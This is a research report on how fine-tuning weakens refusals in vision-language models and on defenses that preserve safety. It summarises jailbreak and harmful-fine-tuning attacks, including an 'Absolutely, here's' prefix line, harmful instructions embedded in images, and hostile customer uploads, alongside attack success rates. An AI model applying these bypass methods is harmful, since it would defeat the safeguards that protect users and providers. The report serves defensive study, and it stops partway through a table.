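# Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods for vision-language models

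## What is a vision-language model, and who can protect it during fine-tuning?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many authors call the same kind of model an MLLM, LVLM or VLLM. Companies adapt these models to their own work by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of their own examples, such as photographs of machine parts with the name of each defect, or scanned forms with the values to extract. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (its learned numbers). Because refusals of dangerous requests depend on those same weights, fine-tuning can weaken them even when every example is harmless. Safety-preserving fine-tuning methods are meant to let the model learn the company's task without weakening its refusals.

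### From an image to an answer

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A projector, which is a small network, converts those vectors into inputs that a language model can process. The language backbone, a pretrained language model, then writes the answer. LLaVA, a much-copied example introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), combines an existing image encoder with an existing chat model, Vicuna.

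Suppose a user gives the successor model, LLaVA-1.5, a photograph of a dog and asks which breed it is. The model works on an image of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder, CLIP, divides the image into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes a grid of 24 by 24, and produces one vector for each square, 576 in all, as *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) describes. The projector comes next. In the original LLaVA it is a single matrix P:

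H = P · Z

Here Z holds the encoder's vectors and H holds the converted ones. Each converted vector is the same length as a word embedding, the vector a language model uses to represent a piece of text (a token). In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5 and found that this improved the model's multimodal abilities.

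The 576 converted vectors and the embedded words of the question now form one sequence, and the backbone reads it as it would read any text. It writes the answer one token at a time:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given the image, the question and the answer so far. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers in the training data more probable. Qwen2.5-VL, a later family of models, works the same way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the image vectors enter the backbone's context like the embedding of any other token.

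The backbone writes every word, so a refusal has to come from it. Most training recipes also change the backbone. LLaVA's developers first trained the projector alone on 595,000 image-text pairs, with the weights of the other two parts fixed, or "frozen". They then trained the projector and backbone together, keeping the encoder frozen. Qwen2.5-VL's developers trained all three parts at once in their second stage, while those of InstructBLIP, an earlier VLM, tuned only the connecting network. *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026) compares frozen and trainable encoders on two Qwen models and reports small differences in accuracy. In most of the work on safety, fine-tuning a VLM therefore means changing the backbone, with or without the projector.

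### Safety alignment and LoRA

Safety alignment is training that makes a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. A developer can train the model on harmful questions paired with safe answers (supervised fine-tuning) or train it to prefer the safer of two answers (preference optimization). Both methods change the model's weights, and later training can change them again.

Much of that later training uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one layer of the backbone, with a weight matrix W. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

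W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. After training, the provider can add BA to W once and store a single matrix of the original size. The weight update, ΔW, is the layer's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. With LoRA, ΔW = BA.

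Training so few parameters saves computing resources, but LoRA can still change how the model responds to dangerous requests, partly because the update BA can alter every entry of W. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, found that LoRA versions of LLaVA-1.5 were less safe than fully fine-tuned ones trained on the same data.

### Three situations in which people train a VLM

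Research on VLM safety draws on three kinds of training, and a result from one need not hold in another.

In *visual instruction tuning*, the developer trains a language model on triples of image, instruction and answer until it can discuss pictures. LLaVA-1.5 used 665,000 such samples. The language model has usually been safety-aligned on text before this stage, but it has not yet been trained to refuse requests that involve images.

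*Customer fine-tuning* starts from a finished VLM that already refuses harmful requests, including those with images. The customer trains it for one task, such as naming dog breeds. Microsoft (2025) published a walkthrough of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o for this task on the Stanford Dogs dataset.

*Safety training* is meant to teach a VLM to refuse harmful requests. Developers use it to align a model initially or to repair its alignment later. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) lists two common versions. One is supervised training on VLGuard, Zong and colleagues' set of about 3,000 image-related instructions with answers. The other is preference optimization on SPA-VL, which has more than 100,000 samples, each with an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

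Safety-preserving fine-tuning concerns the customer's situation, but there is little direct evidence on it. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier work on training a VLM on a sequence of tasks had covered only tuning before safety alignment, not after it. Their experiment comes close to a customer's case. They took LLaVA-1.5 after its first training stage, aligned it on VLGuard and SPA-VL, and then trained it with LoRA on six visual tasks in sequence, though a real customer would probably bring only one.

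Evidence from visual instruction tuning is still useful for customer fine-tuning, because both use the same training objective and update the same backbone weights. It may not carry over fully, since developers use far more data than most customers, and a newly built VLM may be unsafe partly because it was never trained to refuse harmful requests involving images. A defense that works during visual instruction tuning might make up for that missing training without preventing a finished VLM from losing refusals it had already learned.

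The rest of the evidence comes from text-only language models. In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) counted more than twenty defenses for fine-tuning such models that appeared within about a year. Over 60 percent of the 24 defenses they examined had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used, so the published results can seldom be compared directly, even for text. An image also adds vectors to the input (576 in LLaVA-1.5) that text-only tests don't include, and a defense tuned on text may not work on them.

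### What the provider controls

In a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and serves the resulting model. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes what each party controls for text-only models, and the same division applies when the data include images. The customer chooses the data but does not control the training algorithm. The provider chooses the algorithm and its settings, can filter or add to the uploaded data, and can alter the weights before anyone uses the model. The provider also has its own safety examples, but it cannot choose what the customer uploads or know why they uploaded it.

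OpenAI uses these powers in its fine-tuning service. According to its developer guide, *Vision fine-tuning*, a customer may upload up to 50,000 examples with images. OpenAI first scans the images and excludes any that show people or CAPTCHAs. After training, it tests the model in 13 categories of harm, including illicit advice and self-harm instructions, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. These checks can stop an unsafe model from reaching users, but they leave the customer without a usable one. A method that kept the model safe during training would serve both OpenAI and the customer better.

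OpenAI is closing this service. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will stop letting the remaining ones create jobs on 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions will shut down on 14 January. Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning, according to the software company Tessl, whose account concerns fine-tuning in general. Anyone can also download an open model and train it themselves. The safety-preserving methods work there too, but only if the person training the model chooses to use them, since no provider controls the training.

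Providers could try to restore safety by repeating the whole safety alignment after each customer's job. Huang and colleagues give two reasons why they usually do not. The alignment dataset is large, so repeating the process for every request costs too much, and the extra training can damage the skill the customer paid for. These problems have led to interest in cheaper interventions, which are made at different times.

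- *Before customer training*, the provider can harden the base model so that later training dislodges its refusals less easily, for instance by simulating a harmful fine-tune during alignment.
- *During customer training*, it can mix safety examples into the customer's data, freeze some layers, or penalize changes to the weights that matter most for refusal.
- *After customer training*, it can run a short round of safety training, remove part of the weight update, or merge the tuned weights with the original ones.

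This report focuses on methods that belong to the last two points. Other defenses act only when the finished model answers a user, and a provider can add them regardless of what happened in training. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat these training-free methods separately from safety fine-tuning in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*.

### Harmless, contaminated and hostile data

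Huang and colleagues describe an upload by its harmful fraction, p, which is the share of examples that pair a harmful request with a compliant answer. Harmless data, such as the dog photographs, have p = 0 and give a provider little reason for suspicion.

Data can be contaminated, with p above zero, without anyone intending it. Customers collect material from the web or generate it with another model, and do not read all of it. Researchers have the same problem. When Zong and colleagues ran Llama-Guard, an automatic classifier of harmful content, over LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training samples, it flagged 247 (about 0.04 percent), including sexual material and jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around a model's refusals). They suspected that the classifier had missed others.

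Hostile data come from a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals. Huang and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to embarrass the provider by getting its own servers to deliver harmful answers. At the same p, hostile and contaminated data may contain identical examples, which have the same effect in training. But a hostile customer can choose p and write examples that evade the provider's filter, so a defense that works against stray contamination may still fail against hostile data. Good accuracy on the customer's task doesn't show that the model is still safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiments with a text-only Llama 2 model, task accuracy stayed about level as p rose, while harmful answers became more frequent.

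### Three measurements

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful test inputs to which the model does not respond safely, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers score it in different ways. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal keyword such as "I cannot". This test is easy to run, but it can wrongly count harmless answers as successful attacks when a customer has trained the model to answer in one word. For example, if the model replies "poodle" to a request for bomb-making instructions, the test records a successful attack. Other researchers use a language model to judge each answer. *SPARK* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 between its judge and human raters, compared with 0.89 between the human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement.

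*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The text benchmark XSTest measures this with 250 safe questions that look dangerous, such as how to shoot a photo. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) measures it in VLMs as the share of ordinary visual questions that the model refuses.

*Task performance* usually means accuracy on the customer's own task. Careful studies also include general visual benchmarks, because a model fine-tuned to recognize dog breeds can get worse at reading charts.

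A hypothetical example shows why a defense needs all three. A provider uses four methods to fine-tune a VLM to name dog breeds, then tests each resulting model on 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless general requests and 100 dog photographs.

| Treatment | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| Many added refusal examples | 2% | 45% | 88% |
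| Most of the weight update removed | 3% | 3% | 55% |
| Moderate defense | 6% | 5% | 87% |

The model with many added refusals has the lowest attack success rate. It also still names dogs well, so measuring task accuracy as well would not show that it refuses nearly half of all other requests. The model that has lost most of the customer's training scores best on the two refusal measures combined. The moderate defense does not rank first on any measure, but it is the only one of the four that most customers and providers could both accept.

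Published comparisons often omit a relevant measurement. Wang and colleagues' main results give task accuracy and attack success for eight methods but no over-refusal rates, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the safest method also refuses too much. They do report the rise in attack success over the aligned model before the six tasks. Such a baseline is useful for every measurement, because a 6 percent attack success rate is a slight rise if the model started at 5 percent and a large fall if it started at 30.

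## How much safety does ordinary image-text training remove, and why?

The language backbone of a VLM usually starts as a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. Researchers can therefore give the same requests to the chat model and to the VLM built from it, and compare how often each refuses. Several groups did this in 2024 with models from 2023 and early 2024, so their numbers are out of date. They also measured the effect of visual instruction tuning by a developer, not fine-tuning by a customer.

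The safety loss was mostly small for plain text requests and larger for text written to get around refusals. When requests came with an image, some VLMs answered almost all of them.

### VLMs and their own backbones

Zong and colleagues compared two VLMs from 2023 with the language models they were built on, pairing LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna and MiniGPT-v2 with Llama 2 Chat. They gave both models in each pair text without any image, so the differences between them should come from the changed weights. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of stock refusals.

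On AdvBench, a list of 500 harmful instructions, attack success rose from 3.3 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to 6.5 percent for the LLaVA-1.5 built on it. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, it rose from 0.4 to 2.1 percent. The increase was larger from Llama 2 Chat, which complied with none of the instructions, to MiniGPT-v2, at 19.0 percent. Adding a line that told the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's" raised success to 69.4 percent for the smaller Vicuna and 78.3 percent for its VLM, and to 49.8 and 74.2 percent for the larger pair.

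They also used XSTest, which has 250 harmless questions that look dangerous and 200 harmful ones. The table restates their results as refusals and adds the difference between the two columns.

| Model | Harmful questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 90.5% | 26.0% | 64.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 73.5% | 8.8% | 64.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 94.5% | 24.8% | 69.7 |
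| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 90.0% | 14.8% | 75.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 97.0% | 31.6% | 65.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.5% | 11.2% | 72.3 |

Each VLM refused fewer harmful questions than its backbone, but it also refused fewer harmless ones, and the gap between the two refusal rates did not shrink for any VLM. On this test, the VLMs had become more willing to answer in general without becoming worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

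Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, tested three VLMs, each paired with a text-only model: LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna 13B, Qwen-VL-Chat with Qwen-Chat 7B, and InternLM-XComposer2 with InternLM2-Chat 7B. They took four jailbreak prompts and 40 questions from eight prohibited areas from an existing dataset. Combining each question with each prompt gave them another 160 queries. The VLMs received every query twice, once with a related photograph and once with a blank white image. The researchers labeled all 1,800 answers themselves, which avoids the errors of keyword matching. However, their agreement on a sample of 100 was only moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, where 1 is perfect).

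All three VLMs gave harmful answers more often than their backbones. LLaVA produced 6 percent more harmful content than Vicuna on the plain questions and 27.5 percent more with the jailbreak prompts (apparently percentage points). The other two pairs showed the same pattern with less harmful content overall. The VLMs were always given an image and the backbones never were, so this comparison mixes the effect of the new weights with the effect of the image. The image clearly had some effect, since the blank image led to more harmful answers than the related photograph with jailbreak prompts, but fewer on plain questions.

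### Safety fell even after filtering

Zong and colleagues found harmful samples in LLaVA's training data, which left open whether clean data would have reduced safety. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) filtered the data before training. They ran Llama-Guard 3, a newer version of the text classifier, on the questions and answers and an explicit-image detector on the images, and removed any sample that either one flagged. They then turned Llama 2 Chat 7B into a VLM with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe.

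Average attack success on text requests still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 percent, climbing as training went on. It rose from 6.5 to 26.2 percent on SorryBench, a set of harmful requests, and from 10.9 to 58.1 percent on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts. The averages are close to the WildJailbreak figures, presumably because that set is larger. On three sets of attacks that use images, attacks succeeded against the finished VLM 96.2 percent of the time. Llama 2 Chat cannot take images, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and the 96.2 percent may partly reflect refusals the model never learned rather than refusals it lost.

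The damage was mostly limited to refusal. Across seven text tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and multilingual skill, the average score was 51.4 percent before and after training. The refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions fell from 68.0 to 19.6 percent, which most users would count as an improvement.

Llama-Guard 3 both filtered the experiment's training data and judged the answers, so any harmful samples it failed to flag would have stayed in the training set. The paper also reports no Llama 2 model trained on the unfiltered data, so it does not show how much the filtering helped. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Vicuna, where attack success on text rose from 11.6 to 58.7 percent. But all four scores for the Vicuna-based VLM are identical to those they list for the public LLaVA-1.5, so it may be the public model, whose developers did not filter the data in this way.

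### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for these losses. They lead to different expectations and favor different defenses.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Defense it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items in the training data | Training on clean data leaves refusals intact | Filtering the data |
| Changes to the safety layers | Protecting those layers keeps refusals, and protecting other layers does not | Freezing or regularizing the safety layers |
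| A learned habit of complying | The VLM refuses less of everything but can still recognize harm | Adding refusals to the training data |
| Image inputs that move internal representations | The same weights refuse a text request but answer it when an image is attached | Correcting the representations, or training refusals on image inputs |

### Harmful items in the training data

Zong and colleagues tested this directly by retraining LLaVA-1.5 without the 247 samples that Llama-Guard had flagged. On XSTest's harmful questions, the 7B model's attack success rate fell from 26.5 to 22.5 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for Vicuna, so cleaning the data reversed 4 points of the 17-point increase. For the 13B model it reversed 3.5 of 4.5 points, although on 200 questions that is a difference of seven answers. Asking the cleaned 13B model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's" still worked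 63.5 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for Vicuna.

Harmful items therefore explain some of the loss but not all of it, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues' result. These items may matter more for LoRA. The LoRA version of the 7B model started with a higher attack success rate, 31.0 percent, which fell to 21.5 percent after cleaning, about the same as the fully fine-tuned version. Zong and colleagues concluded that LoRA is more sensitive to a small number of harmful examples. Many customers use LoRA, and a few harmful examples make up a larger share of a small dataset. If Zong and colleagues' finding also holds for finished VLMs, filtering customers' data is therefore worth doing, though it would not help customers whose data are already harmless.

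### Changes to the safety layers

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each of which produces a vector called a hidden state for every token. An earlier study of text-only models identified layers 6 to 14 as this model's safety layers, the ones that matter most for telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Lee and colleagues gave harmful text questions to Llama 2 Chat and to the VLM they built from it. At each layer, they compared the two models' hidden states for the last token using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in the safety layers and about 0.2 in the deepest layers. In the safety layers, it was already fairly low early in training.

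These measurements alone are weak evidence. The deepest layers diverged more than the safety layers did. Each layer also works on the output of the layers before it, so a low value at layer 10 may come from a change at layer 4. Freezing layers is a better test. When the researchers kept layers 6 to 14 fixed during training, attack success on text fell from 58.6 to 41.3 percent, while freezing the layers below or above them brought no such gain. (The unfrozen model scores 58.6 percent in this comparison and 54.4 in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference, but the gain from freezing is much larger than it.)

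With images, freezing the safety layers lowered attack success only from 97.3 to 91.5 percent. Lee and colleagues suggest that the backbone's safety knowledge is mostly about text, so preserving it does little for requests made through images. Changes to the safety layers therefore explain part of the safety loss on text but very little of the failure on images.

### A learned habit of complying

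In visual instruction tuning, almost every example shows a model doing what the user asked. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, argue that a model trained this way learns to answer any prompt that comes with an image, which they call a compliance bias. On their account, the model can still recognize a harmful request, but it has seen hundreds of thousands of examples of answering and hardly any of refusing.

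The XSTest results fit this well. The gap between the LLaVA models' refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions did not shrink, and it should have if the models had lost the ability to recognize harm. The drop in harmless refusals that Lee and colleagues found in their Llama 2 model also fits. Their Vicuna pair fits less well, because harmless refusals hardly changed (27.3 percent before, 25.3 after) while harmful answers multiplied. Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 7B refused 8.8 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, while Lee and colleagues reported 25.3 percent for the same model and questions.

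To support their argument, Wang and colleagues briefly trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to refuse harmless medical questions, which cut the success rate of one set of image attacks from 96.4 to 5.6 percent. If the model could not tell which requests were harmful, it probably could not have improved that much without also refusing most other questions. But the same training raised its refusals of XSTest's harmful text questions only from 75.5 to 82.0 percent, compared with 96.5 percent after training on VLGuard. A habit of complying seems to explain much of the failure on images but less of the loss of safety on text.

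For customer fine-tuning with harmless data, this is the most worrying of the four explanations, because even a dataset of a thousand dog photographs labeled by breed contains a thousand direct answers and no refusals. These experiments did not test whether a dataset of that size can outweigh a finished VLM's refusal training.

### Image inputs that move internal representations

The remaining explanation has more to do with the input than the training data. The backbone learned to refuse on text inputs. An image adds a kind of vector that was absent from that refusal training, which may push the backbone's hidden states into a region where refusal does not trigger.

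In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this on three VLMs built on Vicuna: two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and ShareGPT4V. They used VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless pictures; the requests make sense without the pictures. They gave the models each request in five forms and had another language model judge whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

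| Input | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with its picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Request with a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Request with a noisy picture | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Request with a caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

A blank image reduced safety about as much as a real one, and a written description of the picture reduced it little, so the picture's content cannot be the main cause. The paper treats the text-only rows as results for the backbone, but they came from the VLM itself without an image, and the original Vicuna was not tested. The table therefore isolates the effect of attaching an image to a given VLM and does not measure how much safety the training had removed. The effect was smaller when the text was itself a jailbreak. On 330 such prompts, LLaVA-1.5 7B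 gave unsafe answers 21.5 percent of the time with an image and 12.7 percent without.

When the researchers plotted the hidden states of the last input token, inputs with and without images formed clearly separate clusters. To find out whether this separation causes the unsafe answers, they tried to undo it with a method named Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation. In its basic form:

h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank)

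Here h is the hidden state for the request with its actual image, h_text is the state for the request alone, and h_blank is the state for the request with a meaningless image. The difference in brackets gives the direction from the state with an image to the state with text only, and α sets how far to move. With α at 1 and the difference computed separately for each request, the share of unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B fell from 61.5 to 3.2 percent. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with and without pictures, fell from 68.0 to 66.1 percent. With α at 2, the model's answers got worse because the correction moved the states too far.

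This is good evidence that the weights still encode a usable ability to refuse, but it does not quite prove that the shift causes the failures. The model refuses nearly all VLSafe requests when they are given as text alone, but answers more than half of them when a blank image is attached. For those requests, the difference between the text-only and blank-image states reflects refusal as well as the absence of an image, so adding it might produce refusals for either reason.

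Later work supports the general idea. *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* finds that the hidden-state direction separating refused from answered text requests separates them less clearly when images are attached. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that VLMs with a larger distance between image and text embeddings are also less safe. That distance appears during the VLM's pretraining and persists through fine-tuning. The paper proposes keeping it small during pretraining, an option open to the original developer but not to a provider of customer fine-tuning.

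### Do the explanations exclude one another?

The model's tendency to comply must be stored in some of its weights, plausibly in layers 6 to 14. A few harmful examples in the training data would strengthen that tendency. Attaching an image to a prompt could then weaken whatever tendency to refuse remained.

Researchers disagree about whether VLMs forget their safety training. Pantazopoulos and colleagues thought forgetting probably caused the loss of safety, but Wang and colleagues found little support for this. The evidence varies with the type of request. LLaVA-1.5 7B still refused about 98 percent of the VLSafe requests when they came as text, which is hard to reconcile with wholesale forgetting. But the attack success rate on SorryBench, which is also text, quadrupled for Lee and colleagues' model. Some refusals of text requests seem to weaken, while most failures with images seem to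 happen even though the model can still refuse.

The habit of complying and the shift in representations are hard to separate, because either could make a model refuse a request in text but answer it when an image is added. Testing a VLM whose developer trained only the projector could separate them. Its backbone could not have learned the habit, so any failures with harmless images would have to come from the input. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran this test.

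For a provider whose finished VLM has already learned to refuse harmful requests with images attached, the shift should be a smaller problem, because the model learned those refusals on shifted representations. Customer training could still teach it to comply, or change its safety layers. Adding refusals to the customer's data and protecting the backbone should therefore suit the provider's problem better than correcting the shift, though this is an inference from how the models work, not a measured result.

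### Newer model families

The filtered-data experiment, the layer comparison and the test with five kinds of input seem to have been run only on models of the LLaVA generation. Lee and colleagues measured three other VLMs from 2024: LLaVA-NeXT 8B, Phi-3-Vision and MiniCPM-V 2.6. Attack success was between 56 and 86 percent on text and above 90 percent with images. They did not test the models' backbones, so the figures don't show how much safety the VLMs had lost.

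Developers of current VLM families do more training after the visual stage. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) lists InternVL3.5 (August 2025) with more advanced preference optimization and reinforcement learning, and Qwen3-VL (October 2025) with improved safety alignment. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes Qwen3-VL's training as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, part of which aims at human preferences. It also cites a recent analysis that found the family compliant on standard safety tests but not robust against more elaborate attacks. Because later training may have restored some of the safety that visual training removed, comparing such a model with its backbone would not isolate the effect of visual training. The high attack success rates of LLaVA-1.5 are therefore a poor guide to how safe a current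 VLM is before a customer fine-tunes it.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (September 2026) reports that attaching an image unrelated to the request still changes how readily a VLM refuses. The effect appeared with two kinds of unrelated image and persisted when the prompt told the model to ignore the image. Its size depended on properties of the image file that carried no information about the request. Refusal tests before and after customer fine-tuning therefore need to use the same image files, because a change of file could be mistaken for a change in safety.

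## Does adding multimodal safety examples to the training data work?

When a customer's data contain no refusals, a provider can add some through image-based safety examples, either during the customer's training or in a short round afterwards. Both approaches make the VLM refuse far more harmful image requests. The side effects depend mainly on how much ordinary data accompanies the safety examples. With too little, the model also starts refusing harmless requests.

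The main experiments on VLMs took place during or just after visual instruction tuning. The most detailed evidence on fine-tuning an already aligned model comes from text-only work.

### What VLGuard contains

Zong and colleagues built VLGuard from five existing image collections. They took 2,000 training images, 900 of them from a set of Flickr photographs labeled for privacy. The rest were hateful memes, political memes, deceptive advertisements, and pictures of objects such as weapons and alcohol. The dataset covers four kinds of harm (privacy, risky behavior, deception and hateful speech), with nine subcategories such as violence and disinformation.

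GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, judged whether each image was harmful and wrote the text to go with it. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction and a refusal that explained the problem. One such image contains advice for curing ringing in the ears at home, and the instruction asks the model to follow it. For a harmless image, GPT-4V wrote two instructions, one to answer and one to refuse. For a picture of a woman watching a musician, the first instruction asks what her expression suggests, and the second asks for personal details about the people shown. Because both instructions come with the same picture, the model has to use the text to decide whether to refuse.

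Zong and colleagues describe 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless training images, but a table in their appendix reverses the two numbers. Either way, each image has exactly one refusal, so about 2,000 of the roughly 3,000 instruction-answer pairs are refusals. A separate test set has 1,000 images from the same five sources.

### How large a share do the safety examples make up?

Mixed fine-tuning, which means training on task data and safety examples together, minimizes a sum of two losses:

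L = L_task + λ · L_safety

L_task is the average loss on the customer's examples, L_safety is the average loss on the safety examples, and λ is the weight on L_safety. A provider that adds m safety examples to n customer examples and averages the loss over all of them has in effect chosen λ = m/n.

Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 dog photographs and the provider trains in batches of 128.

| Safety examples added | Share of all data | Average number per batch | λ |
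|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.5% | 0.6 | 0.005 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 6 | 0.05 |
| 3,000 (all of VLGuard) | 37.5% | 48 | 0.6 |

The top row has about the same proportion of safety data as LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 training samples with VLGuard added. The same safety dataset that makes up a tiny fraction of a developer's training data can therefore make up more than a third of a customer's fine-tuning data.

The number of safety examples can also be a misleading guide to their influence, because many training programs average the loss over tokens. A breed name is about two words long, while VLGuard's answers average about 58. The 250 safety examples would then contain some 14,500 words of answers, compared with 10,000 in the customer's 5,000 examples. Nearly 60 percent of the words the model learns to produce would come from safety examples, which make up only 5 percent of the dataset. The provider can control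 the balance by averaging the loss separately for the safety and customer examples and choosing λ directly.

### Mixed and post-hoc safety fine-tuning

Zong and colleagues made their mixed version by adding VLGuard to LLaVA-1.5's training data and running the second training stage with its usual settings. Each safety example appeared once, scattered among hundreds of thousands of ordinary ones.

For post-hoc safety fine-tuning, Zong and colleagues started with the finished LLaVA-1.5 and trained it for three epochs (passes over the data) on VLGuard plus 5,000 random samples from the original training data. Full fine-tuning of the 7B model took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. Safety examples made up over a third of this dataset, compared with under half a percent in the mixed version.

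The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first four columns of numbers are attack success rates. FigStep tests the model with harmful instructions written as text inside an image. The AdvBench column uses prompts with the added line asking for an answer that begins "Absolutely, here's".

| Training | AdvBench with added line | FigStep | Harmful request, harmless image | Harmful image | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
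|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 78.3% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 8.8% |
| Mixed, full | 10.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 17.6% |
| Mixed, LoRA | 11.2% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Post-hoc, full | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 19.2% |
| Post-hoc, LoRA | 12.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 22.8% |

The timing and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning made little difference, although LoRA had been less safe without safety data. Refusals of harmless questions roughly doubled but stayed below Vicuna's 26 percent. The results in the two columns on VLGuard's own test set are the least surprising, because its images come from the same collections as the training images. The drop on FigStep is better evidence, since its images came from elsewhere. MiniGPT-v2, which Zong and colleagues had trained for only one epoch, improved less and still answered 12.4 percent of the harmful-image requests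 after post-hoc training.

Accuracy on visual questions changed little after safety training. The 7B model averaged 61.4 percent on ScienceQA and VizWiz (questions that blind people asked about their own photographs) before safety training, 62.6 after full mixed training and 62.8 after post-hoc training with LoRA. Post-hoc training lowered the 13B model's accuracy by about half a point at most. The 7B model's small gains may not come from the safety examples, because removing the 247 flagged samples and retraining also raised its score, to 62.2.

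### What has to accompany the safety examples?

When Zong and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on VLGuard alone, it refused 58.4 percent of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding 5,000 ordinary LLaVA samples reduced this to 19.2 percent, and adding 5,000 text-only instructions from another dataset instead reduced it to 18.9 percent. Average accuracy on the two visual tests didn't reveal the problem, since it was 61.6 percent even for the model trained on VLGuard alone. XSTest contains only text, so the result doesn't show that text-only instructions would also prevent refusals of harmless requests with images.

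The problem persists in newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites Rong and colleagues' finding that training Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard raised its refusal rate for harmless requests from 21 to 95 percent on MOSSBench, a multimodal over-refusal test. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that too much safety data does harm, and it combines VLGuard's 2,000 examples with 10,000 ordinary ones.

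Zong and colleagues also varied the amount of safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples while keeping the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to improve refusals of plainly harmful text. Larger numbers made the model more resistant to the "Absolutely, here's" line without stopping it from answering harmless questions.

The images in the safety data matter too. A model trained on a text-only safety dataset instead of VLGuard resisted the AdvBench attacks at least as well, but FigStep still succeeded 87.0 percent of the time, and harmful requests about harmless images succeeded 85.1 percent of the time. In another test, Zong and colleagues removed all privacy examples from a set of 500 safety images. The model trained without them still refused every harmful privacy image. It may have learned to recognize harm in general, or only to refuse more readily.

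### A less favorable result

Lee and colleagues tested VLGuard in both orders and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their main results use different backbones for different methods, so the table shows their smaller comparison, where every model uses Vicuna 7B. The last two rows show preference-based training, one with text alone (SafeRLHF) and the other with images (SPA-VL).

| Training | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless XSTest questions refused | Visual accuracy |
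|---|---|---|---|---|
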